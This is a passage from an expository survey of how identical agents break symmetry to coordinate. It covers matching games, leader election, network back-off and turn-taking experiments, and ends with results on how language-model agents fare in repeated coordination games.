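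The agents need the third round only 13% of the time, but they must have agreed on the rule beforehand, as Goranko and colleagues assume for most of their own protocols. The most common split of eight agents across the five places is 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, so three of the places each have a number of agents that no other place has. Reason alone doesn't tell the agents to prefer the busiest of these three, so Goyal and Janssen's objection applies here.

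Under complete visibility, $n$ indistinguishable agents can guarantee a match among $m$ places if and only if $m$ cannot be written as a sum of prime factors of $n$, with repeats allowed.

A structural protocol can fail with six agents and five places, since $5 = 2 + 3$. Suppose the agents are arranged in a circle, and the places in one circle of two and one of three. The first agent picks some place, the second agent picks the next place in that circle, and so on. Because 2 and 3 both divide 6, the pattern continues from the last agent back to the first, and the group is spread evenly over two or three places. Shifting every agent and every place one step along their circles leaves this history unchanged. If the protocol allows the first agent to make some choice in the next round, it must therefore also allow the others to continue the pattern from that choice, so the agents might fail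 in the same way in every round.

If $m$ is not a sum of prime factors of $n$, with repeats allowed, the agents can always narrow down the places until they meet. They group the places by how many visitors each had. At least one group's size is also not such a sum, because otherwise $m$ would be one. Everyone then picks within that group. Every divisor of $n$ above 1 is a sum of prime factors of $n$, so the group's size is either 1 or not a divisor of $n$. If it isn't a divisor, the agents can't spread evenly over the group, so it splits again. Eventually they reach a group with a single place, where they all meet.

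| Agents | Numbers of places that rule out a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | Every even number |
| 3 | Every multiple of 3 |
| 5 | Every multiple of 5 |
| 6 | Every number above 1 |
| 7 | Every multiple of 7 |

Six agents can therefore never guarantee a match, while seven agents often can. Kuusisto and Rönnholm leave the shortest average times for more than two players to future work because they expect the analysis to be highly complex. Large groups may lose little by having no guarantee. A hundred agents choosing at random between two places split evenly only 8% of the time. If they pick again at random after a tie and otherwise join the majority, they need about 2.1 rounds on average.

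### A known ranking

If all the agents know a ranking of the group, they never get stuck. When the meeting places are separate and every agent sees where all the others went in round one, any number of agents can meet in round two by going where the highest-ranked agent went.

Goranko and colleagues prove more general bounds that hold for every win-lose game, including games in which one agent's choice doesn't settle what the others should do. Their protocols depend on what agents can see:

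- *Complete visibility.* The most senior agent repeats their first choice. The others now have fewer options that can still win, and the most senior of them settles next. One agent settles in each round, so the group needs at most $n$ rounds.
- *Local visibility.* The second most senior agent searches for the most senior one, which takes up to $m-1$ further rounds, while everybody else waits. Then the third searches, and so on, for a total of at most $1+(m-1)(n-1)$ rounds.
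- *Minimal visibility.* The most senior agent stays put, and the others work through all their combinations like the digits of an odometer. One agent changes place every round, the next changes after each full cycle of the first, and so on. With separate meeting places, this takes up to $m^{n-1}$ rounds.

With eight agents and five options each, the bounds are as follows. The last column gives the number of rounds that is enough if the options are separate meeting places:

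| Visibility | Aids | Bound for any win-lose game | Enough for separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Ranking and contact | 4 | 2 |
| Complete | Ranking | 8 | 2 |
| Local | Ranking | 29 | 5 |
| Minimal | Ranking | 78,125 | 78,125 |

Under local visibility, the seven junior agents can all search for the most senior one at the same time, and each needs at most five rounds to visit every place. They can't use this shortcut under minimal visibility. The agents don't know how their private lists of places line up, and each round succeeds for only one in 78,125 possible alignments, so a plan that works for every alignment needs at least 78,125 rounds. The ranking lets the agents avoid repeating combinations, which cuts the average from 78,125 rounds to about 39,000.

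A ranking openly drops the assumption that nothing distinguishes the agents. In effect, it gives each agent a name and gives everyone a rule for using the names.

### Different patience thresholds

Different patience thresholds, which let two walkers get past each other on the pavement, introduce the same kind of asymmetry less explicitly. In a larger group, all the agents repeat their first-round choices until the least patient one switches to a new choice and keeps it. The rest adapt to that choice and wait for the next least patient agent to switch.

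Goranko and colleagues show that if all the thresholds differ and visibility is complete, the group succeeds within $N+1$ rounds, where $N$ is the sum of all thresholds except the largest. With thresholds from 1 to 8, the group needs at most 29 rounds. With separate meeting places, it needs only three, because everyone can follow the first agent who moves.

Something has to make the thresholds different, though. Goranko and colleagues suggest that the designers of a team of artificial agents could do this, which amounts to numbering the agents. If eight agents instead draw their thresholds at random from 1 to 100, at least two of them draw the same number a quarter of the time. Thresholds also don't help under minimal visibility. Two agents choosing among three meeting places may keep moving in an order that preserves their mismatch, however patient each is.

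### Coordination by contact

Goranko and colleagues also consider agents who can talk once they have coordinated with each other, for example by meeting at the same place. If they can then stay in touch from a distance, say by exchanging phone numbers, a group that outnumbers its meeting places needs no ranking and only local visibility:

1. At least two agents meet in round one, because there are more agents than places.
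2. Each group that has formed makes its place a home base. One member goes to search the other places, and the rest stay.
3. Agents who are alone wait until a searcher finds them and sends them to the searcher's base.
4. When two searchers meet, they merge their groups and tell everyone at one base to move to the other.

This takes at most $m+1$ rounds, or six for eight agents and five places. Partners must be able to communicate while apart. Suppose four agents form two pairs, and each pair sends out a searcher. The searchers may swap places, so that each meets only the agent who stayed at the other base. If the searchers can't call their partners, the two pairs have no way to agree on where to merge.

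Contact also speeds up coordination by ranked agents with complete visibility. They form pairs in round two, and the pairs join into groups of four in round three. Members of a group can agree on their next choices, so the group moves as a single agent. Group size doubles each round, so $n$ agents need at most $1+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds.

Without a ranking, two agents that meet have to decide by talking which of them searches and which stays. Identical agents can't do this without independent randomness. The bound of $m+1$ rounds assumes that agents can make this decision whenever they meet.

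### Identical processors that have to choose a leader

The same limit applies to leader election. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved that identical deterministic processors cannot always elect a leader, even though they can exchange messages. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise the argument with a ring of four processors. If opposite processors start in the same state and receive the same messages, they stay in the same state, so whenever one decides it is the leader, the other does too.

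Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* applies the same reasoning to a ring of any size in which all the processors start out alike. A single leader is as useful as a full ranking because, as Fokkink points out, a network with a leader can give every processor a name, for example by numbering them in the order a message from the leader reaches them.

History can still help if the agents' surroundings differ. *History Trees and Their Applications* (Viglietta, 2024) describes a way to track when identical agents in a network become distinguishable. Two agents that look alike remain so until they receive different sets of messages. In one example, four agents start out alike, but two of them have two neighbours of another type and the other two have one. After one exchange of messages, the first pair can be distinguished from the second.

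As in the coordination games, once agents can be told apart, they always can be. But in a fixed network of $n$ deterministic agents, history after the first $n-1$ steps doesn't distinguish any more agents. Each step either splits some set of agents that look alike or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step changes anything. There can be at most $n$ such sets, so agents that look alike after $n-1$ steps will always look alike.

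*Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022) shows that agents of this kind, without a leader, can find out what proportion of them started with each input, but not how many of them there are. Viglietta also shows that with one leader they can all arrive at the correct number, $n$, within $2n-2$ steps, as long as the network is connected at every step.

Itai and Rodeh's remedy for symmetric rings is to give each processor its own random numbers. All $n$ processors know the size of the ring and start as active. When $a$ of them are active, the election proceeds in phases:

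1. Each active processor becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$.
2. Each candidate sends a message round the ring, so every processor can count the candidates.
3. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain active for the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With two processors, this is the pavement game again, and it takes two phases on average. That average approaches only 2.44 as the ring grows, although each phase takes longer because messages have further to travel. The election never produces two leaders, but it might in principle go on forever.

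Itai and Rodeh also describe a faster version that uses more of the history. The processors record when each message passes as well as how many pass. Candidates are at different points on the ring, so this record usually singles out one processor, even if there are several candidates. The average number of phases falls to about 1.58.

Both versions require the processors to know the size of the ring. Itai and Rodeh prove that if processors don't know the size at all, they can't reliably determine it and know when to stop. A long enough ring almost certainly contains a stretch that behaves, by chance, just like a short ring, and processors there would stop with the wrong answer. But knowing the size to within a factor of two is enough to elect a leader.

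### Random back-off

Machines on a computer network also need to take turns, often without information about how many others are waiting. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes a system of 100 machines along a kilometre of shared cable. If two machines start sending at about the same time, their signals collide and neither gets through. Both stop, and each waits a random time before trying again. After each further collision, a machine doubles its average waiting time.

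If $Q$ machines are waiting, the best plan is for each to send with probability $1/Q$ in every short time slot. The chance that exactly one does so is

$$Q\cdot\frac1Q\Big(1-\frac1Q\Big)^{Q-1} = \Big(1-\frac1Q\Big)^{Q-1}.$$

This probability is 50% for two machines and 42% for four, and it approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as the number of machines grows. It is also the chance that Itai and Rodeh's processors produce a sole candidate in one phase. But those processors know how many of them are active, while a machine on the cable has to estimate $Q$ from its own collisions. This history indicates roughly how crowded the cable is, but not which machine should go first, so the machines still rely on chance to decide that.

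This works well if a collision wastes little time compared with a successful transmission. Metcalfe and Boggs calculate that if 256 machines were always waiting to send, the cable would carry useful data 98% of the time with 4,096-bit packets, but about 37% of the time with 48-bit packets.

### Coordination across a social network

In a large population, people may see only their neighbours' choices, and the pattern of connections limits how well they can coordinate. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies agents who choose between two actions and want to match their neighbours. The agents don't care which action they match on, and their strategies treat the two alike. Before choosing, each can send messages to agents up to $r$ links away.

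Agents more than $2r$ links apart have no information in common, so they choose independently. A network much wider than this can't reliably agree on one action, but most neighbours may still match. Hutchcroft and colleagues measure failure to coordinate by inefficiency, twice the share of neighbouring pairs that mismatch. It is 0 if everyone matches and 1 on average if everyone tosses a coin.

Agents on a long line can coordinate well by dividing into communities of $2r+1$ neighbours. The agent in the middle of each community tosses a coin and privately tells the others what to do. Only neighbours on opposite sides of a border can mismatch, and they do so half the time, so the inefficiency is $1/(2r+1)$. With $r=10$, about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs mismatch. Nobody gains by deviating, because agents at a border know what their own community will do but not what the neighbouring one will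 do. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that on a large ring whose size is a multiple of $2r+1$, no strategies of this kind do better.

If the messages are public, an agent with more neighbours in another community than in its own may want to follow the other community's leader. Removing such agents from their communities solves the problem, but it can multiply the guaranteed limit on inefficiency by the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

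The plan fails on a network that branches like a tree. If a community consists of the first ten levels of a binary tree, more than half its members are on the border. Larger communities don't help, because any finite community in an infinite binary tree has at least as many links to the outside as it has members.

Hutchcroft and colleagues call a network $(\varepsilon, r)$-amenable if cutting at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its links can divide it into communities that each have a member within $r$ links of all the others. They prove two main results:

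- On such a network, agents who follow community leaders can keep the average inefficiency at or below $\varepsilon$.
- If agents achieve an average inefficiency of $\varepsilon$ by any strategies that treat the two actions alike, the network must be $(\sqrt{8\varepsilon}, r)$-amenable.

For example, an inefficiency of 0.005 is possible only if cutting a fifth of the links would divide the network into such communities. The proof of the second result uses a measure of how much each agent's choice depends on the random messages of each nearby agent. Neighbours who nearly always match must depend on nearly the same agents. If every agent picks a leader from those who influence them, neighbours can therefore usually pick the same one, and the agents who share a leader form a community.

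In the first result, somebody again has to supply the asymmetry, here the borders and leaders. Hutchcroft and colleagues show that agents can create these themselves by sending random messages if the network looks the same from every agent's position. The agents then need to communicate over up to $4r$ links, and the limit on inefficiency rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon(1+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.056 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

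The second result also limits what agents can learn from history. If they observe only their neighbours' choices, an agent's choice in round $t$ can depend only on agents within $t$ links. On large tree-like networks, neighbours therefore can't match reliably in the early rounds, whatever rule they use to interpret the record. But information can spread quickly across such networks. In a random network of a million agents with three links each, most pairs are about twenty links apart, so information from one agent could reach most of the others in about twenty rounds. On a ring of a million agents, most neighbours can match much earlier, but information takes 500,000 rounds to reach the opposite side.

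## Agents that prefer different outcomes

Unlike the walkers on the pavement, who don't care which side they pass on, two friends who want to go to a concert together may prefer different programmes. Suppose one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's choice together than their own choice alone. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, or the battle of the sexes, after an old example about a married couple.

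Each friend can insist on their own favourite or give way. If a shared evening is worth 3 to the friend who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, the payoffs are:

| | Second friend insists | Second friend gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **First friend gives way** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Swapping both the friends and the concerts leaves the game unchanged, so a structural protocol must give both friends the same probability $p$ of insisting. They meet only if one insists and the other gives way. If both tossed a coin, they would meet half the time and earn 1 each on average. But against a partner who tosses a coin, insisting earns 1.5 on average and giving way only 0.5, so each friend would insist instead of tossing a coin.

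In the only symmetric equilibrium, each friend insists on their favourite concert with probability $p$. Insisting earns $3(1-p)$ and giving way earns $p$, which are equal at $p = 3/4$. The friends then meet 37.5% of the time and earn 0.75 each, less than the 1 that either would earn if they always met at the other's favourite. If the favourite is worth $x$ instead of 3, they insist with probability $x/(1+x)$ and meet with probability $2x/(1+x)^2$, which falls towards zero as $x$ grows. In Haller and Crawford's games, the best attainable plan is an equilibrium because the players have identical payoffs. When the friends prefer different concerts, the best plan may not be an equilibrium because each may want to deviate from it.

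### Turning a difference into roles

If the friends play repeatedly, they can randomise until one insists and the other gives way. A shared rule can then use this difference to assign roles in later rounds. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) compares two such rules. Under the bourgeois convention, both repeat their choices, so the friend who got their favourite gets it again. Under the egalitarian convention, they swap choices, so the other friend gets their favourite.

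If $x = 1$, the friends have no conflict, and the two rules are equally good, so Goyal and Janssen's objection to Haller and Crawford applies. Over two rounds, friends meet 1.25 times on average if they share a rule and 0.75 times if they don't. (Bhaskar prints 1.5 instead of 1.25, which is inconsistent with his figure of a 75% chance of meeting in round two.) Friends who pick a rule at random meet once on average, the same as if they ignored the record.

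Now let $x = 3$, and let both rounds count equally:

1. If the friends make the same choice in round one, nothing distinguishes them. They play the one-round equilibrium in round two, which is worth 0.75 to each.
2. Under the bourgeois convention, a friend who insists while the other gives way earns $3+3=6$, and the other earns $1+1=2$. If the partner insists with probability $q$, insisting earns $0.75q+6(1-q)$ and giving way earns $2q+0.75(1-q)$. These are equal at $q = 21/26$, or about 0.81.
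3. Under the egalitarian convention, the friend who insists earns $3+1$ and the other earns $1+3$. Neither role is better, so each friend can toss a coin in round one.

| Rule | Chance of insisting in round 1 | Meet in round 1 | Meet in round 2 | Total for each friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the record | 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.50 |
| Bourgeois | 0.81 | 31% | 57% | 1.76 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 50% | 69% | 2.38 |

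The first round matters more under the bourgeois convention. If players discount the second round by $\delta$, the better role is worth $(1+\delta)(x-1)$ more than the worse one under this convention, but only $(1-\delta)(x-1)$ more under the egalitarian one. Any conflict therefore makes the egalitarian convention strictly better, and Bhaskar concludes that a little conflict can help players coordinate by giving them a reason to choose one rule.

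This reason is weak when the conflict is slight. With $x = 1.1$, the egalitarian convention is worth 1.312 to each friend and the bourgeois one 1.309, so the friends would have to treat a difference of a quarter of a percent as decisive. For small conflicts, the advantage shrinks roughly with the square of $x-1$.

In longer games, the best rule makes the total payoffs of the two roles as equal as possible. Bhaskar shows that a finite game has a single best rule for almost every discount factor $\delta$. An endless game has a single best rule if $\delta$ is at most $1/2$, which is to give whoever gave way first their preferred outcome in every later round. More patient players can equalise the roles exactly in infinitely many ways, so they again have to choose among equally good rules.

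### What an unequal division costs

The same conflict arises when $n$ players must each take a different job and some jobs pay more than others. Kuzmics and colleagues call these allocation games. Each player demands one of $n$ different amounts, and nobody gets anything unless all the demands differ. The two-player version is the battle of the sexes.

Once their demands have differed, patient players can divide the payoffs in almost any way. But most unequal divisions are hard to sustain in equilibrium, because players who expect one will compete for the better roles. In an endless battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1 and $\delta = 0.9$, the two simplest rules compare as follows:

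| After the first success | Chance of insisting before it | Average rounds until it | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same roles | 0.95 | 11.1 | 1.00 |
| Take turns | 0.57 | 2.0 | 1.81 |

Payoffs are discounted averages. More patience doesn't help friends who keep the same roles. If the partner almost always insists, a friend who gives way gets the worse role almost immediately, and that role has a payoff of 1. In equilibrium, insisting can't be worth more than giving way, so the wait for the partner to give way cancels the whole advantage of the better role. If the friends take turns, their average payoff approaches 2 as they become more patient.

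Kuzmics and colleagues prove more generally that players who use the same probabilities in every round before the first success can't come arbitrarily close to an efficient but unequal division, however patient they are. They also show that in a game where one role pays 1 and the other 0, very patient players can't expect more than 0.75 per round from either role in any symmetric equilibrium, counting the initial delay.

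This leaves many patterns that divide the payoffs equally. One gives the better role to whoever has earned less so far. For two very patient players, A and B, this produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. If the players are patient enough, this sequence divides payoffs more evenly than any repeating pattern, but no machine with a finite number of states can generate it. Finite games can have even less regular solutions. With five rounds left and payoffs that shrink by a twelfth each round, the most even division gives one player the better role twice and then the other player three times.

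Taking turns needs only three states: randomise, insist next and give way next. No efficient plan for two players has fewer states. Kuzmics and colleagues predict that people will take turns, since this is the simplest way to get nearly all the available payoff.

### Turn-taking in the laboratory

Kuzmics and colleagues tested the prediction in 13 sessions with 10 to 16 Caltech students each. Students played ten matches per session in anonymous groups of two or three, randomly regrouped for each match. A match either lasted 20 rounds or ended with probability $1/12$ after each round. In pairs, the two amounts were 30 and 10 points, or 30 and 1.

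After their first success, pairs coordinated in 93% of the remaining rounds. Of the 298 pairs with at least one round left, 81% took turns perfectly from then on, and 89% were taking turns at the end. In one session, the screen showed the difference between the partners' total earnings to encourage the lower earner to go next, but 74% of pairs still took turns perfectly.

The students also competed less for the better role than the one-round equilibrium predicts. With 30 and 1 points at stake, each player in that equilibrium demands 30 points 97% of the time. Players who expect to take turns should demand 30 points about 63% of the time, and the students did so 49% of the time. Across the five two-player sessions, the students' figure ranged from 49% to 73%. The frequencies differed significantly from the predictions in 12 of the 13 sessions, although most of the differences were small.

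Groups of three found it much harder to settle on a pattern, and it mattered what they could see:

| Group and feedback | Rounds coordinated after the first success | Perfect pattern from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 93% | 81% |
| Three players, own payoff only | 34% | 3% |
| Three players, others' choices visible after the first success | 68% | 30% |

Three players can rotate through the amounts in either of two directions. All the groups that rotated moved from lower to higher amounts, but the buttons on their screens were also ordered from lowest to highest, so they may have just moved from left to right. With amounts of 30, 20 and 10, the groups that found an efficient pattern used a simpler one, in which two players swapped the highest and lowest amounts while the third kept the middle one.

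The two-player results are good evidence that people can agree, without talking, on how to continue from a success, but weaker evidence about why they do. Kuzmics and colleagues show that players can take turns without caring about fairness, but students who took turns because they thought it fair would have behaved in much the same way.

### Why simple learning rules miss the pattern

In an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, 24 pairs played 50 rounds of a battle of the sexes that gave one player 18 points and the other 6 when they matched, and 3 each when they didn't. Most pairs averaged close to 12 points per player per round, which suggests that they took turns. Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues point out in *Learning Strategies* (2002) that standard learning models don't reproduce this result. Fictitious play settles on one player's preferred outcome, and reinforcement learning over single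 actions leads to outcomes scattered among the game's three equilibria.

These models record how well each action does or how often the partner chooses it, but not the order of the actions. If the partner alternates between insisting and giving way, a fictitious player comes to believe that the partner insists half the time. Insisting then seems to earn $(18+3)/2 = 10.5$ on average and giving way $(6+3)/2 = 4.5$, so the fictitious player insists in every round and fails to coordinate in every second one.

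To remedy this, Hanaki and colleagues have simulated players learn about whole strategies. The candidates are all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two states can follow in a game with two actions. A player uses one strategy for several rounds, records the average payoff, and then tends to choose strategies that have earned high payoffs. A population of 1,000 players first learns over many thousands of rounds with changing partners. Pairs then play 50 rounds, as in the laboratory.

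Four strategies dominated after the long first phase. Two of them alternate regardless of what the partner does, while the two most common adjust to the partner. In one of these, a player who has insisted gives way in the next round and keeps giving way until the partner has had a turn. Many of the simulated pairs learned to take turns with these four strategies, although nothing in their payoffs rewarded fairness.

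This shows that self-interested learning can produce turn-taking, but it isn't a strong test of how people learn to take turns. Hanaki and colleagues tried many parameter settings and reported the one that performed best across four games. They also limited the players to very simple strategies, which favours turn-taking over more complicated ways of sharing.

### Language models

GPT-4 made the same mistake as the fictitious player. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, first released in 2023) had it play ten rounds with a program that alternated between the two options. When they matched, the player who got their favourite scored 10 points and the other scored 7. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched the program half the time and scored 50 points. It could have scored 85 by following the program's pattern. Changing the labels,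 the cover story or the payoffs made no difference.

However, GPT-4 could predict the program's moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the next move, it was correct from round five on as a player and from round three on as an observer. When they told it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round five and matched the program's move in 80% of rounds. In another experiment with 195 people, this prompt also improved GPT-4's coordination with them.

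The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this result, but some later models do coordinate in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated play, GPT-4o did so moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85% across a group of six games, two of which were versions of the battle of the sexes. These rates don't show whether agents take turns, because agents also coordinate when one always gives way.

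Agents can alternate between actions without taking turns. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested small open models in Snowdrift, a related game in which each player earns 3 if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents, both agents switched actions in every round. But in 88% of these pairs, the agents had not first broken symmetry, so they switched in step, both giving way in one round and both insisting in the next. Each agent averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what it would have earned if the two had taken turns or had both always given way.

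### Different standards of fairness

In the examples with two friends, the payoffs are mirror images, so taking turns is an obvious way to share. This is less clear if one player has more to gain. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from 2021, consider a version in which Bach pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky pays 2 to each. The payoffs distinguish the players from the start, but several standards of fairness now give different answers:

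| Standard | Best pattern | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Highest product | Take turns | 3, 1.5 |
| Best for whoever gets less | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |

Stastny and colleagues trained agents that cooperate according to one standard and punish partners who deviate from it. When two independently trained agents both maximised the total payoff, they earned an average of 3.87 and 0.97 per round. Two agents that both penalised inequality earned 2.00 each. When one agent of each kind played together, both earned 0.00, because each punished the other for following a different standard.

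The designers could prevent this by agreeing on a standard beforehand, but that may be difficult for complex systems. Stastny and colleagues also suggest that agents could announce which standards they accept and pick one at random from those they have in common. An agent that accepts several standards is more likely to share one with its partner, but it is also easier to exploit, since the partner can get its way by accepting only the one the partner prefers.

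## What language-model agents do with earlier rounds

GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between two options, but it didn't act on its predictions. In that game the players preferred different outcomes, so insisting on its preferred option may have looked attractive in itself. Hayler and colleagues avoided this by using small games in which both players always receive the same reward. They tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and the history before choosing each move. A code agent writes a program for each player before the game starts, and the programs make all the choices.

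### Five levers and ten rounds

Permuted Levers is a repeated version of $CM_5$. In each of ten rounds, two players each pull one of five equal levers, and they score a point if they pull the same one. The levers are numbered so that a language model can refer to them, but the game shuffles the numbers separately for each player at the start. Both players know this. If both pull "lever 1" in the first round, they match one time in five. From the second round on, each player can see which lever the partner pulled, translated into their own numbering.

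Loop avoidance, the fastest protocol for five options, takes $7/3$ rounds on average to produce a match. Players who then stay on that lever score in that round and in every later one, so they average $11 - 7/3 \approx 8.67$ points. Other plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Average score | Games without a single match |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random in every round | 2.00 | 10.7% |
| Guess until the first match, then repeat | 6.43 | 10.7% |
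| Wait-or-move, then repeat | 8.40 | 0.2% |
| Loop avoidance, then repeat | 8.67 | 0% |
| One player repeats and the other copies | 9.20 | 0% |

The last plan works only if the players have different roles. The text agents do, because Hayler and colleagues give each one its player index. The two agents would still have to expect the same player to lead, but they could use the order of the player numbers to decide who that is.

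The two models that played as text agents both scored well below 8.67 and 9.2. Each played 50 games with a copy of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24, with standard errors of just under 0.4. Grok did no better than players who guess until they match, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better. However, each model matched at least once in 49 of its 50 games, while guessing would have left about five games without a match. The models seem to have lost points by matching late or by failing to stay matched, but the scores don't show which.

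### A rule that fails against its own copy

As a code agent, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the following rule for Permuted Levers:

1. Start with your own lever 1.
2. After a mismatch, compare the partner's lever with yours. If its number is higher, switch to it. Otherwise, stay.
3. After a match, repeat your choice.

Claude's explanation was that one player would see a higher number and follow, while the other would see a lower number and stay. That would be true if both players used the same numbers. But each player compares the levers in their own numbering, and both start at the lowest number they have. Suppose that they start at different levers, red and blue. The first player numbers these 1 and 4, and the second numbers them 3 and 1:

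| Round | First player pulls | Second player pulls | Next step under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red (own lever 1) | Blue (own lever 1) | Both see a higher number and follow |
| 2 | Blue (own lever 4) | Red (own lever 3) | Both see a lower number and stay |
| 3 onwards | Blue | Red | Both stay |

The players swap once and then stay mismatched for the rest of the game. They score 10 if they happen to match in round one and 0 otherwise, which gives an average of 2 and a failure rate of 80%. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 when both players ran the same program, and they never matched in 79% of games.

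When Hayler and colleagues instead paired programs that Claude had written on separate occasions, the average rose to 9.18. This would make sense if Claude sometimes reversed the rule, so that a player follows lower numbers and ignores higher ones. Two copies of that version also fail, because both see a higher number after the first mismatch and neither moves. But if one player follows higher numbers and the other follows lower ones, only the first player moves, and they match in round two.

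DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that starts at lever 1 and copies the partner's last choice after every mismatch. Two copies of it keep swapping levers forever. The program does well when paired with Claude's rule. Both players switch after a first mismatch, but then Claude's player stays while DeepSeek's switches back, so they match in round three and average 8.4 points.

Averaged over five models, the programs scored 4.6 when paired with themselves, 6.1 with another program by the same model and 5.5 with programs by other models. This game requires agents to break symmetry, which is harder with a copy, although agents usually do best with their own copies. Each model wrote separate code for the two players, so it could have avoided the problem in self-play by making one lead and the other follow, but no model averaged more than 6.6 with itself.

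The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 6.54, close to the 6.43 that players would get by guessing until they match. Its average rose to 8.36 when Hayler and colleagues added a "coordination-friendly definition" to the prompt, a short list of general principles that developers could agree on without agreeing on any particular game. The hand-written version tells agents to avoid signals they could replace with equivalent ones and roles they could swap. The new average is close to the 8.40 for wait-or-move, so Gemini may have switched to a rule of that kind. The same instruction made no clear difference for the text agents in this game.

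### Standing still in a tunnel

Hayler and colleagues based a second symmetric game, Narrow Tunnel, on a recording of two driverless Waymo cars that each tried to let the other pass. In the game, two agents start at opposite ends of a passage and have to swap places, but only one of them fits through the middle at a time.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent enters the tunnel first. Either rule works if both agents follow it. But if Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If the programs switch roles, both agents try to enter the tunnel and block each other. Either standoff shows that the partner follows a different rule, but a program with no instruction for reacting to a standoff can't use that information.

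Such standoffs also occurred between programs written by the same model. Each Claude program got its two agents through in six turns, the fewest possible, when it controlled both, but two of the three pairs of separately written Claude programs stayed stuck. Text agents almost never got stuck. Grok 4.1 Fast had no failures, and GPT-5.2 failed 2% of the time. These agents could reconsider after every turn, but they also had the advantage of playing only with copies of themselves.

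### One round of signalling and ten

In the games so far, both players know everything except the partner's next move. History can also help players give meaning to a signal. In Cat and Dog, a game from earlier work on zero-shot coordination, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to name the animal. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess, which gains them both 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. He can also decline to guess and gain half a point.

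If Alice and Bob had agreed that "on" means cat, they would always score 10. But "on" could equally well mean dog, and if they each choose a meaning independently, they are as likely to lose 10 points as to gain them. Without a shared convention, their best plan is for Alice to remove the wall, which leaves them with $10 - 5 = 5$ points.

GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 when paired with a copy of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 because, as Alice, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell which one it was. In a failed game between two different models, Gemini 3 Pro identified any meaning as arbitrary but still chose "on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on".

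The models did worse when they were told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and switched the light on for both animals in the rest. It apparently relied on its copy to share a convention that it didn't apply consistently itself.

Ad-Hoc Conventions is the same game over ten rounds, with two levers (blue and red) instead of animals and two signals (square and circle) instead of the light. Alice can reveal the right lever in every round, which earns 50 points in total. But the players can now use the first round to create a convention:

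1. Alice sees that blue is right and sends a square. Bob can't interpret this yet, so he takes the half point.
2. Both then learn that blue was right. The square is now the signal that went with blue, and the circle is the unused one.
3. Alice sends a square whenever blue is right and a circle whenever red is right. Bob guesses correctly in the other nine rounds, and they finish with $0.5 + 9 \times 10 = 90.5$ points.

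Bob still has to assume that Alice won't reverse her signals, just as walkers who have passed each other once have to assume that both will repeat their steps. Hayler and colleagues also devised a harder version. Alice presses one of two buttons, and a hidden wiring, which stays the same for all ten rounds, determines which signal Bob sees. Alice doesn't see the signal and Bob doesn't see the button, so shared ideas about what squares and circles mean can't help them in round one. The text agents' average scores with copies of themselves were:

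| Game | Best plan without names | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Both models when told to avoid arbitrary conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | −0.75 | 4.50 | 5.00 and 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 90.5 | 95.80 | 82.71 | 50.00 and 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden wiring | 90.5 | 82.01 | 76.95 | 49.64 and 49.91 |

Grok's score of 95.80 is higher than history alone would allow, so its copies probably agreed on what the signals meant from the start in most games. The version with hidden wiring better tests whether agents learn from earlier rounds. Both models scored far above 50 in that version, so these agents can form a convention during play. They did so less reliably than the best plan would, since 8% of Grok's games and 14% of GPT-5.2's ended no better than if the agents had revealed every time.

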